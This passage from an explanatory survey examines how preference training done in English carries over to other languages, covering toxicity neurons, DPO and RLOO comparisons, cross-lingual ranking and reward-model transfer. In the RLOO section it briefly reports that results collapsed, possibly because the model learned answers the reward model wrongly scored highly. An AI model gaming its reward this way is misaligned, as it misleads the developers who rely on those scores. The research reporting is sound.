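Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function, not the $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. Each term in the sum belongs to one neuron. The activation $a_j$ is large when $x$ resembles the pattern that the key vector $k_j$ detects. The block scales the value vector $v_j$ by $a_j$ and adds the result to the representation. Multiplying $v_j$ by the model's output matrix shows which words $v_j$ makes more likely.

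mGPT has 24 layers with 8,192 such neurons each, or 196,608 in total. To find those involved in toxicity, Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations, to separate toxic from non-toxic English comments. They picked the 100 value vectors that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Then they ran the model on toxic English prompts and kept the neurons with a positive average activation, which left 36.

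The probe was about 94% accurate on held-out comments, but calling every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time.

Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages at once. One raises the probability of "propaganda", the start of the Russian word for it, and the German "Politiker". Another promotes words for women and sex in English, Russian, German, Dutch and Greek. But Li and colleagues could not assign a toxic theme to at least a dozen of the 36, some of which promote fragments of names or pairs of capital letters.

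The key vectors also respond to toxic prompts in many other languages, although the 36 neurons were selected using English prompts. After DPO, the neurons' average activation was lower in all 17 languages.

Together, these findings offer an explanation of how training on English pairs can make Korean text less toxic. A Korean insult produces an internal representation similar to that of an English one, so it activates some of the same keys. The matching value vectors then make abusive words, including Korean ones, more likely. Training on English pairs lowers these activations, which makes the Korean words less likely even though they never appeared in the training data.

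Razin and colleagues' proof about unseen tokens does not rule out transfer between languages, because it holds only for fixed representations, and here training changes them. Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely altered the toxic value vectors in GPT-2. Instead, small changes throughout the network shifted the representations away from the patterns that activate those vectors. The model could still produce toxic text when Lee and colleagues reactivated the vectors.

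### Do these neurons explain the effect of DPO?

Li and colleagues tested the neurons' influence by changing their activations directly, without any DPO. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons reduced mGPT's average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising four of them made the model complete the phrase "I want to" with sexual content in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

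This is good evidence that the neurons can control toxicity in several languages. It doesn't establish that DPO works mainly through them, because the researchers chose how much to change the activations, and DPO may change them by much less.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test on four other models, using the same training pairs. They took each original model and set the activations of its toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect. Changing the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe reproduced about 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

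Yang and colleagues instead found small changes spread over all the MLP neurons. The changes in roughly half of the neurons reduced toxicity and the rest increased it, with a net reduction. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity promoted toxic words and became less active, while others opposed toxic words and became more active. Copying the changes in all the toxicity-reducing neurons into the original models reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and more than its full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The result could exceed DPO's full effect because this experiment left out the changes that increased toxicity.

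Yang and colleagues tested only English prompts and did not test mGPT, so their results don't refute the claim that toxic neurons respond to many languages. But they make it doubtful that 36 neurons account for most of the transfer. The Korean improvement may depend on a broad overlap between English and Korean representations, involving many neurons that each have a small effect. Researchers could test this by copying the post-DPO activations of the 36 neurons into the original mGPT and measuring how much toxicity falls in each language.

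Researchers have since looked for similar overlap in other safety behaviour. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), for example, describes neurons that affect refusals in both English and other languages.

### Can one predict which languages will benefit?

If transfer depends on shared representations, it should be strongest in languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. They recorded the model's representations of 200 RTP-LX prompts that exist in every language. The task is to match a prompt in, say, Czech to its English translation using only these representations. They computed the accuracy at each layer and averaged the results.

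The correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in the smaller BLOOM model, 0.66 in the larger BLOOM model and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish had high retrieval accuracy and large falls in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

A correlation of 0.73 means that retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. With so few languages, the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. Languages with high retrieval accuracy also tend to have more pretraining data and to resemble English in script and vocabulary, so any of these could be the underlying cause. Li and colleagues did not use retrieval accuracy to predict the result for a language before testing it.

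Neplenbroek and colleagues found less consistent results with a related measure, the average cosine similarity between English sentence representations and those of another language. Greater similarity went with more detoxification in the Gemma 2 models and less in Aya Expanse, and had no reliable relationship with detoxification in the Llama 3.1 models or Aya 23. This isn't an exact repeat, since cosine similarity and retrieval accuracy are different measures, but a general rule about shared representations should hold for both.

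A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, predicted improvement more consistently. In the Gemma and Llama models, languages with a larger share improved more, with rank correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The Aya models, whose developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, showed no clear relationship. Closeness to English did not guarantee a large improvement either, since Dutch improved little on average across the newer models, although it had been among the best languages in mGPT.

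These predictions give developers only a rough indication of whether English pairs are enough. Testing the trained model in the target language is safer if a person or a tool can judge its output.

### What the toxicity scores leave out

Li and colleagues also needed a judge for every language they studied, so they used the 17 RTP-LX languages that Perspective API supported. All 17 have a moderate or large amount of text available, and Swahili is not among them. The weaker results for languages with less pretraining data suggest that transfer would be poorer still in low-resource languages, but the experiment didn't include any. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) calls the transfer of safety between languages unreliable and notes that methods developed in English often do worse in low-resource languages.

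The average scores may also hide weaker results on culture-specific toxicity. RTP-LX includes prompts written for particular cultures, but Li and colleagues did not analyse those results separately. A model could improve greatly on translated English insults but hardly at all on local ones, and the average might not show the difference.

*Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective API consistently gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, on both Twitter and Wikipedia data. Such a bias can't by itself create a fall in scores between two tests of the same language, but it can distort comparisons between languages, including the correlation with sentence retrieval. If the scorer added 0.1 to every German text's score, a true fall from 0.5 to 0.15 (70%) would appear as a fall from 0.6 to 0.25 (58%).

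The training pairs and the test scores may also reflect the same narrow definition of toxicity. The classifier that steered GPT-2 towards toxic text was trained on a dataset of comments released by Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective API, the tool used for the test scores. Yang and colleagues used a different scorer, Detoxify, and still found large reductions in toxicity after DPO, but only in English.

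The models were also continuing a text rather than answering a user, and only for twenty tokens, which is often less than a full sentence. Li and colleagues give an English and a Spanish example in which the trained mGPT turns a threat into a quotation from a news story. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed the same tendency in models trained with DPO, although the original models already showed it to some extent. Treating an insult as a quotation is an effective way to avoid adding to it in a short continuation, but it would be of little use to a chatbot whose user had just insulted it. Even the experiments with instruction-tuned models measured toxicity only in short continuations.

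Other researchers will soon be unable to repeat the original scoring because Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. To compare a new model with the 2024 results, researchers will have to regenerate the old models' continuations and score both sets with another classifier.

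## Improving answers in 23 languages with English or multilingual pairs

Developers usually want preference training to make answers more accurate, more complete and better written, not just less toxic. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested whether English pairs improve answers in other languages in these broader ways. With DPO, English pairs clearly improved the model's English answers but made a barely measurable difference in other languages. An online method that used the same English prompts did better.

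### The training pairs

Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned for 23 languages but had not trained on preferences, so any change in its answers comes from the preference stage. The 23 languages include Persian, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, but not Swahili.

The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Two other Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command R+, built for multilingual use, answered in the prompt's language. Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated its answer. A Cohere reward model chose the better answer. Aya 23 wrote neither answer, so the pairs were off-policy.

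From this material the researchers built four training sets:

- 50,000 English pairs
- 50,000 pairs in five languages (English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese), with 10,000 in each
- 50,000 pairs in all 23 languages, with about 2,200 in each
- 230,000 pairs in all 23 languages, with 10,000 in each

### How RLOO differs from DPO

Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23 on each set with ordinary offline DPO and, separately, with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an online method. RLOO uses only the prompts from the training set. For each prompt $x$, the model in training writes $k$ new answers, and the reward model gives answer $y_i$ a score $R_i$. RLOO compares each score with $\bar{R}_{-i}$, the average score of the other answers, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

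$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\big(R_i-\bar{R}_{-i}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Dang and colleagues used $k=2$, which simplifies this to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_1-R_2\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Each RLOO update thus makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, much like a DPO update. But the model itself generates the answers, and the size of the update depends on the difference between their two scores. DPO uses only which answer was chosen, regardless of how much better it was. As in the older reinforcement learning objective, a penalty keeps the RLOO model close to the reference model.

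### Gains with and without training pairs in the language

The test used 200 general instructions, translated into each language, that avoided references to particular cultures or places. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answer with the original Aya 23's answer and could declare a tie. It was told to look for an answer that was in the right language, addressed the request, made sense and read fluently.

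Because of the ties, a model can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still be better than the original. The table therefore gives wins minus losses, in percentage points. For the multilingual training sets, the figures for the other 22 languages are calculated from the published averages.

| Training set | DPO, English | DPO, other 22 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, other 22 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
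| English, 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

The first row measures zero-shot transfer from English. DPO's lead over the original model was 18.5 points in English and 2.0 points in the other languages. RLOO gained less in English, but nearly all of its gain appeared in the other languages too. (The rounded win and loss rates for RLOO give 7.0 rather than 7.3, but the published averages over all 23 languages fit 7.3 better.)

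Training on five of the 23 languages leaves 18 without any pairs. In those 18, wins exceeded losses by 3.8 points with DPO and by 19.4 with RLOO. Adding a few training languages therefore greatly improved RLOO's transfer to languages it had not trained on, without increasing the total number of prompts.

In that experiment, the published averages imply a lead of about 4 points with DPO and 13 with RLOO for the four non-English training languages. These languages had 10,000 pairs each but did not do visibly better than languages that had none. Spreading the same 50,000 pairs over all 23 languages raised DPO's lead in the non-English languages to 10.0 points. Using more than four times as many pairs per language then added only half a point. For DPO, the number of languages seems to matter more than the number of pairs in each, although four languages are too few to settle this.

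DPO's average win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2% when the data grew from 50,000 to 230,000 pairs. But its loss rate also rose, from 37.1% to 39.0%, so much of the apparent improvement came from fewer ties.

### Is a lead of two points more than chance?

Dang and colleagues did not report error bars for these averages, but the win and loss rates allow a rough estimate. Count each comparison as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If $w$ and $l$ are the win and loss rates, the variance of a single comparison is

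$$w + l - (w-l)^2$$

For DPO trained on English pairs, $w$ was 0.429 and $l$ was 0.409 in the other 22 languages, so the variance is about 0.84. If all 22 × 200 = 4,400 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.84/4400}$, or about 1.4 points. The same calculation for the other experiments gives the following results for languages with no training pairs.

| Training set | Method | Wins minus losses | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
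|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| English | RLOO | 7.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 to 10.0 |
| 5 languages | DPO | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 6.8 |
| 5 languages | RLOO | 19.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 to 22.4 |

DPO's lead of 2.0 points after English-only training is not clearly above zero, but the result doesn't rule out transfer, since the interval includes a modest gain of four points.

The true intervals are probably wider because the comparisons are not independent. The 200 instructions are the same in every language, and an instruction that suits the trained model in Czech may well suit it in Polish. If the results for the same instruction in any two of the 22 languages had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be multiplied by 1 + 21 × 0.1 = 3.1 and the standard error would rise from 1.4 to about 2.4 points. RLOO's 7.3 and 19.4 would still be clearly positive, but DPO's 3.8 would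 not. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

Results for single languages are much less certain, with a standard error of six or seven points. After DPO on the largest dataset, the lead ranged from 26.5 points in English to −10.5 in Spanish. The model had trained on 10,000 Spanish pairs, and the Spanish result could be due to chance.

### Do other languages interfere with English?

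When the 50,000 pairs were split across 23 languages, DPO's win rate in English was 44.5%, compared with 52.0% after English-only training. Dang and colleagues took this as a sign of negative interference, in which training on one language worsens performance in another.

A shortage of English data is a simpler explanation for the fall in the English win rate from 52.0% to 44.5%. Splitting the 50,000 pairs among 23 languages left about 2,200 in English. The largest dataset had 10,000 English pairs and 220,000 in other languages, and the English win rate was 57.5%, the highest in the experiment. If the other languages had caused the fall, this dataset should have produced a larger one. The fall is also only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be partly chance.

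Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for interference more directly in *CONGRAD* by comparing gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of pairs would change the model's parameters. If the gradients for German and Korean point in partly opposite directions, an update that helps one language harms the other. The researchers removed these opposing components and added the languages' gradients together to get a shared direction, then kept only the half of the new preference pairs that agreed best with it. They ran DPO on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B in ten languages, and their filter beat the alternatives in those languages and in others. However, most of the filters they tried beat training on all the pairs, so some of the gain may come from discarding poor pairs rather than avoiding conflict.

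### Why online training may have transferred better

RLOO corrects mistakes in Aya 23's own answers. DPO trained the model on differences between answers from Command and Command R+, which may have had other faults. If Aya 23 makes similar mistakes in English and Czech, correcting its own English answers should improve its Czech answers more than training on the other two models' answers would. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

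After tuning each method, Dang and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, with a learning rate ten times as high for RLOO. These settings do not have quite the same effect in both methods, but RLOO's may have allowed it to change the model more. RLOO also used new scores from the reward model throughout training, while DPO used one fixed label per pair.

A direct comparison of the two English-trained models supports the idea that DPO's gains were more specific to English than RLOO's. RLOO's answers beat DPO's by 4.0 points across all 23 languages but lost by 9.0 points in English. With 200 prompts, the English difference is not much larger than its standard error.

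With the online method RLOO, results on the largest dataset deteriorated badly after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scored highly. Such answers may be easier to find when there are more languages. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO on the model's own answers slightly outperformed online DPO on Danish tasks.

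Dang and colleagues also tested summarisation in 15 languages. After English-only training, DPO led the original model by 10.9 points and RLOO led it by 22.2. DPO appears to transfer better here than it did on general instructions, but some of its lead may reflect longer summaries rather than better ones, because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Summaries averaged 138 tokens from the original model, 234 from the best DPO model and 171 from the best RLOO model.

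### Translated answers give the label away

The non-English pairs may also have taught the model to avoid translated-sounding text, which is much simpler than learning to answer well. In each pair, one answer was a machine translation and the other was not. The reward model ranked the translated answer worse 91% of the time, so a model could reduce its DPO loss on most of these pairs just by making translated-sounding text less likely.

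Dang and colleagues did this deliberately to steer Aya 23 away from "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translated text, which users would probably welcome. But this choice makes the comparison between training sets harder to interpret. English pairs contain no translated answers, so switching to multilingual pairs adds both new languages and a very easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. Some of DPO's rise from 2.0 to 10.0 points in the non-English languages may come from that added distinction. The judge was instructed to look for fluent text, so a model that had learned only to avoid translationese would still have won more comparisons.

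RLOO did not train the model on the Command answers, so the model could not learn from the pairs to avoid translated-sounding text. It could still learn this from the reward model, if the reward model gives such text low scores regardless of its source.

The same problem affects the evidence that the reward model is reliable. It agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons, averaged over the 23 languages, but these comparisons were also between answers from Command and Command R+. If the Command answers were again translations, agreement could be high mainly because both models chose the untranslated answers, even if their judgements of helpfulness differed.

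Researchers could separate these effects by having Command R+ write both answers in the prompt's language. The two answers in each pair would then differ in quality, but neither would be a translation.

Many developers instead translate both answers of an English pair. This removes the giveaway, but *CAPO* (2025) warns that such pairs often carry over wording and biases from the source language. It is uncertain how much this harms the trained model in practice. *SambaLingo* (2024) compares two Russian models trained with DPO, one on machine-translated pairs and the other on human-written data. The model trained on translated pairs won 50.47% of the comparisons. The datasets also differed in the quality and variety of their questions, so the near-tie does not establish that translated pairs are as good as native ones.

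### Adding English answers to the pairs

More recent experiments try to make better use of English preferences when a language has little data of its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, introduced Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). It takes a prompt in, say, Swahili and ranks four answers: the chosen Swahili answer first, then the chosen English one, the rejected Swahili one and the rejected English one. If $s_i$ is the implicit reward of answer $i$, the ranking part of the loss is

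$$\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

With two answers and a weight $\Delta_{ij}$ of one, this is the DPO loss. With four answers, the weights determine how much each comparison counts in the loss. The aim is for the model to learn from the English answers without starting to reply in English.

The researchers had GPT-5 translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages and trained a separate model for each language. Their DPO baseline used both the translated pairs and the English originals, and combined the DPO loss with ordinary supervised training. The table shows how often each model beat one that had only had supervised fine-tuning, after a correction for length, so 50% means no improvement. Each cell gives the DPO baseline first and CRPO second.

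| Model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 57.8 / 64.2 | 57.9 / 63.8 | 54.3 / 63.0 | 38.6 / 44.1 | 34.9 / 37.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 60.2 / 62.5 | 59.2 / 68.0 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 46.2 / 61.8 | 34.8 / 53.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 55.7 / 62.8 | 56.0 / 66.8 | 51.5 / 62.9 | 28.0 / 50.8 | 24.6 / 48.7 |

The DPO baseline worsened all three models' answers in Swahili and Bengali, even though they had trained on pairs in those languages. The same Swahili training improved all three models' English answers, so it had not failed entirely. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training becomes unstable when a model is weak in the language. Pairs in the target language therefore do not guarantee improvement in the languages a model handles poorly, where developers need it most.

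CRPO did better in every comparison, but part of its advantage in Swahili may come from getting the model to answer in the right language, since the judge penalised answers in the wrong one. When the researchers ranked even the rejected Swahili answer above the chosen English one, Llama 3's win rate in Swahili rose from about 62% to 67%. This change made little difference or lowered the win rate in the other four languages.

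The experiment did not include a model trained with DPO on English pairs alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement those pairs would have produced by themselves, or whether adding the Swahili pairs made the answers worse.

### Learning from other languages before adapting

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, tried to prepare a model so that it could learn a new language's preferences from just 100 pairs. Their method, MAML-DPO, looks for starting parameters $\omega$ that would have a low DPO loss after a small update on any one language:

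$$\min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}_\tau\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_\tau(\omega)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a language, $\mathcal{L}_\tau$ is its DPO loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of the trial update. Ordinary multilingual DPO, by contrast, searches for parameters that already have a low loss in the training languages. The researchers ran each kind of training on several languages and then continued with DPO on 100 pairs in the target language. They also trained a model on those 100 pairs alone. The table gives win rates against the untrained model.

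| Model and target language | 100 target pairs only | Multilingual DPO first | MAML-DPO first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, Arabic | 53.7% | 61.1% | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 270M, Indonesian | 49.0% | 63.6% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 3 270M, Kannada | 59.3% | 57.4% | 78.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, French | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, Romanian | 57.3% | 58.2% | 62.8% |

Training on preferences in other languages usually helped, and those languages did not have to be closely related to the target language. BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after training on Romance languages, on a mixture of Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese and three Indian languages.

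The large gains for Gemma should be treated with some caution, because a model with 270 million parameters is easy to beat. In one example, the untrained model replied in English to a Romanian request for marketing advice, while the MAML-DPO model replied in faulty Romanian. The judges were reward models that the researchers had trained on the same preference dataset, so the judges may share its biases. With 40,000 target pairs, BLOOM did better after ordinary multilingual DPO than after MAML-DPO.

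This work also has no English-only DPO baseline. Its initial training did not include English, so the results concern transfer between other languages.

### English is not always the best source

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing English with other training languages on equal terms, although it uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, instead of DPO. The researchers trained nine models on logic and mathematics puzzles in 11 languages, one language at a time. In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each puzzle, a program checks them, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely.

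Training in any of the 11 languages improved puzzle-solving in all the others. For French puzzles, accuracy rose by 25.6 percentage points after training in French, 24.6 after Spanish and 21.8 after English. For Swahili puzzles, it rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, 20.5 after Telugu and 17.3 after English, which gave the smallest gain of any training language.

The puzzles were in different languages, but in all these runs the researchers rewarded the models for reasoning in English. The runs therefore compare languages for the prompts, not languages for reasoning. Many of the differences between source languages are only a few points, and each comes from a single training run per model.

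English prompts more clearly helped models keep skills that the training did not cover. Several models became much worse at hard mathematics when trained without English prompts. Averaged over all 11 training languages, Qwen3-4B lost 20.7 points on hard problems in languages other than the one it had trained on, while its results on easy mathematics hardly changed. Training on English prompts avoided most of this loss.

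Training on puzzles should transfer across languages more easily than preference training. A puzzle has the same correct answer in every language, so preferences don't shift between languages, and a program can check a Swahili solution as reliably as an English one.

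## Ranking non-English answers with a reward model trained on English preferences

For most requests, no program can check whether a Danish or Swahili answer is good, so a person or a model has to judge it. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott tested whether a reward model trained only on English preferences can judge answers in other languages. They used its scores to make preference pairs in those languages, then ran ordinary offline DPO on the pairs. Because DPO here trains on pairs in the target language, any improvement is evidence that the ability to recognise a better answer carries over from English, not that the effect of DPO does.

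### Building pairs from a model's own answers

The researchers took 20,000 English prompts from the data used to fine-tune OLMo 3 and machine-translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B, each generated 64 answers to every prompt. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the answers. Its preference data was all English, but its developers had started from Qwen3-8B, a multilingual language model, so it could already process the other languages.

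For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the prompt's average. Earlier work in English had found that this worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer.

Suppose the 64 answers to a Danish prompt have an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the best answer scores 16. The target score for the rejected answer is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. If the three lowest scores are 1.5, 3.2 and 4.3, the rejected answer is the one with 4.3, which is closest to the target. DPO receives the prompt, the best answer and the rejected answer, but not the scores.

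The model in training wrote both answers, so these pairs avoid the translation giveaway in Dang and colleagues' data.

### Why scores need not be comparable across languages

Reward models can score the same content differently in different languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test that kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answers into other languages. Two of the reward models favoured English answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) also reports scores that vary with language.

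Such differences need not spoil the pairs. Suppose an ideal judge would give an answer the score $R$, but the reward model gives Danish answers $aR+b$ instead, where $a$ is positive. If the ideal scores for a prompt have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward model's scores have average $a\mu+b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$. An answer's distance from the target for rejection becomes

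$$\big|(aR+b)-(a\mu+b-2a\sigma)\big| = a\,\big|R-(\mu-2\sigma)\big|$$

Every answer's distance from the target grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the same answer is still closest to it, and the highest-scoring answer also stays the same. If the reward model scored every Danish answer in the example five points lower, the target would fall from 4 to −1 and the pair would not change.

Errors that affect some Danish answers more than others, such as points taken off for an unfamiliar idiom, can still change the pair.

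This argument also requires both answers in a pair to be in the same language. They were when the researchers trained a separate model for each language, but this is less clear for the models they trained on all seven languages together. The paper defines the joint dataset as the single-language datasets combined. But it also reports checking that the joint pairs did not simply consist of a chosen answer in English and a rejected answer in another language, which suggests that some pairs mixed languages. In a mixed pair, a constant bonus for one language could determine which answer scores higher.

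EuroLLM's average scores differed by no more than about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a standard deviation of about six within each language. This makes a large bonus less likely but doesn't rule it out. If EuroLLM writes worse Danish than English, a fair reward model should score its Danish answers lower, so similar averages could hide a bonus for Danish.

### Small changes on structured tests

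The researchers first tested the models on EuroEval, a collection of tests with known answers that covers areas including reading comprehension, general knowledge and word meanings. The table gives each model's original score and the change after DPO, in points.

| Language | EuroLLM-9B, original | Trained on one language | Trained on all seven | aya-3B, original | Trained on one language | Trained on all seven |
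|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 65.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 | 48.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | 68.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 58.5 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| English | 56.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | 54.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| French | 52.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 45.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| German | 47.4 | +1.0 | +1.2 | 42.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Italian | 54.3 | +3.6 | −1.3 | 51.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | −1.3 | +0.9 | 42.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

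EuroLLM improved in 10 of the 14 cases. The paper's text says aya-3B improved in 11, but its results table shows seven, and none of aya-3B's scores changed by more than 0.6 points. EuroLLM's largest changes came from single tests. Its score on an Italian knowledge test rose by 9.4 points, while the other two Italian scores rose by less than one. A 10.3-point fall on one Spanish test outweighed gains on the other three.

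DPO at least preserved what the models could already do, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the translated data lowered most scores, by up to 11.3 points.

The researchers also trained EuroLLM with DPO on English pairs alone, a baseline missing from several of the multilingual experiments in the previous section. Averaged over the six other languages, English pairs raised scores by about 0.4 points and pairs in the target language by about 0.9. Without Italian, however, English pairs raised scores more, by 0.6 points compared with 0.3. These tests therefore provide little evidence that the target-language pairs were necessary. The researchers did not report the same comparison for open-ended answers, where they found larger gains.

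After joint training, EuroLLM also improved slightly in three languages that had no training pairs, gaining 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. This is zero-shot transfer, although all three languages have close relatives among the training languages.

When the researchers trained EuroLLM on aya-3B's answers instead of its own, its average gain after joint training fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. They conclude that it matters whether a model trains on its own answers, which would fit the earlier result that online RLOO transferred better than DPO. But aya-3B is also smaller and weaker than EuroLLM. Its best answer to a prompt may be worse than an ordinary answer from EuroLLM, so the quality of the answers could also explain the smaller gain.

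### Two judges disagree about the size of the improvement

The researchers tested open-ended answers with 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and maths. Two other language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral-Small-2509, compared each jointly trained model's answers with those of its original version. The win rates below, in per cent, are corrected for answer length and count a tie as half a win, so 50% means no improvement.

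| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge | aya-3B, Qwen judge | aya-3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |

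The Qwen judge comes from the same model family as the reward model that labelled the pairs, so it may overstate the improvement if both score the same kinds of answers highly. The gains were smaller in almost every case when the judge was Magistral, which comes from a different developer.

Magistral is also the less accurate judge, which by itself would push its win rates towards 50%. If a judge picks the better answer with probability $a$ and the worse one otherwise, the measured lead over 50% is the true lead times $2a-1$. On M-RewardBench, a multilingual test for judges and reward models, the Qwen judge was right 90.8% of the time and Magistral 78.9%, so the leads Magistral measures should be about 70% as large as Qwen's.

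This simple model works well for EuroLLM, whose average lead of 6.2 points with Qwen predicts a lead of 4.4 with Magistral. The actual lead was 4.2. For aya-3B, the average lead of 11.0 points with Qwen predicts 7.8 with Magistral, but the actual lead was only 1.8. Magistral's lower accuracy can't easily explain a gap that large, so shared preferences may have inflated aya-3B's results. The calculation is rough because a judge's accuracy on the benchmark may differ from its accuracy on two versions of the same model. People did not judge any of the answers.

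The gains also look modest beside a stronger model. According to the Qwen judge, the original EuroLLM won only 10% to 17% of comparisons with Gemma 3 12B, depending on the language. DPO raised the win rate by at most 4.9 points, and lowered it in Italian.

The researchers repeated the procedure with EuroLLM in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, training on one language at a time. The Qwen judge preferred the DPO version in all four. This extends the result to languages with much less text, but all the languages in the experiment are European and use the Latin script.

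### Human judges and a controlled comparison

An earlier test of reward-model transfer did use human evaluators. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, not DPO. In best-of-n, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the model itself. Native or advanced speakers then compared the results with answers the model gave before either method was applied. The table gives win rates for Spanish answers.

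| Task and method | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Dialogue, best-of-n | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The English reward model clearly improved Spanish summaries, by about as much as the Spanish one did. The dialogue result is much weaker. With only 100 comparisons, a win rate of 52% has a standard error of about five points, so the difference from 50% could easily be chance. The paper's headline figure of more than 70% is for the opposite direction, where a Spanish reward model chose English dialogue answers.

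The English dialogue reward model agreed with people on 68.4% of Spanish pairs, but a rule based only on length agreed on 68.1%. The dialogue reward models made the same choice as that rule in only about 73% of cases, so they were not just judging length. Still, part of what transfers may be a preference for longer answers.

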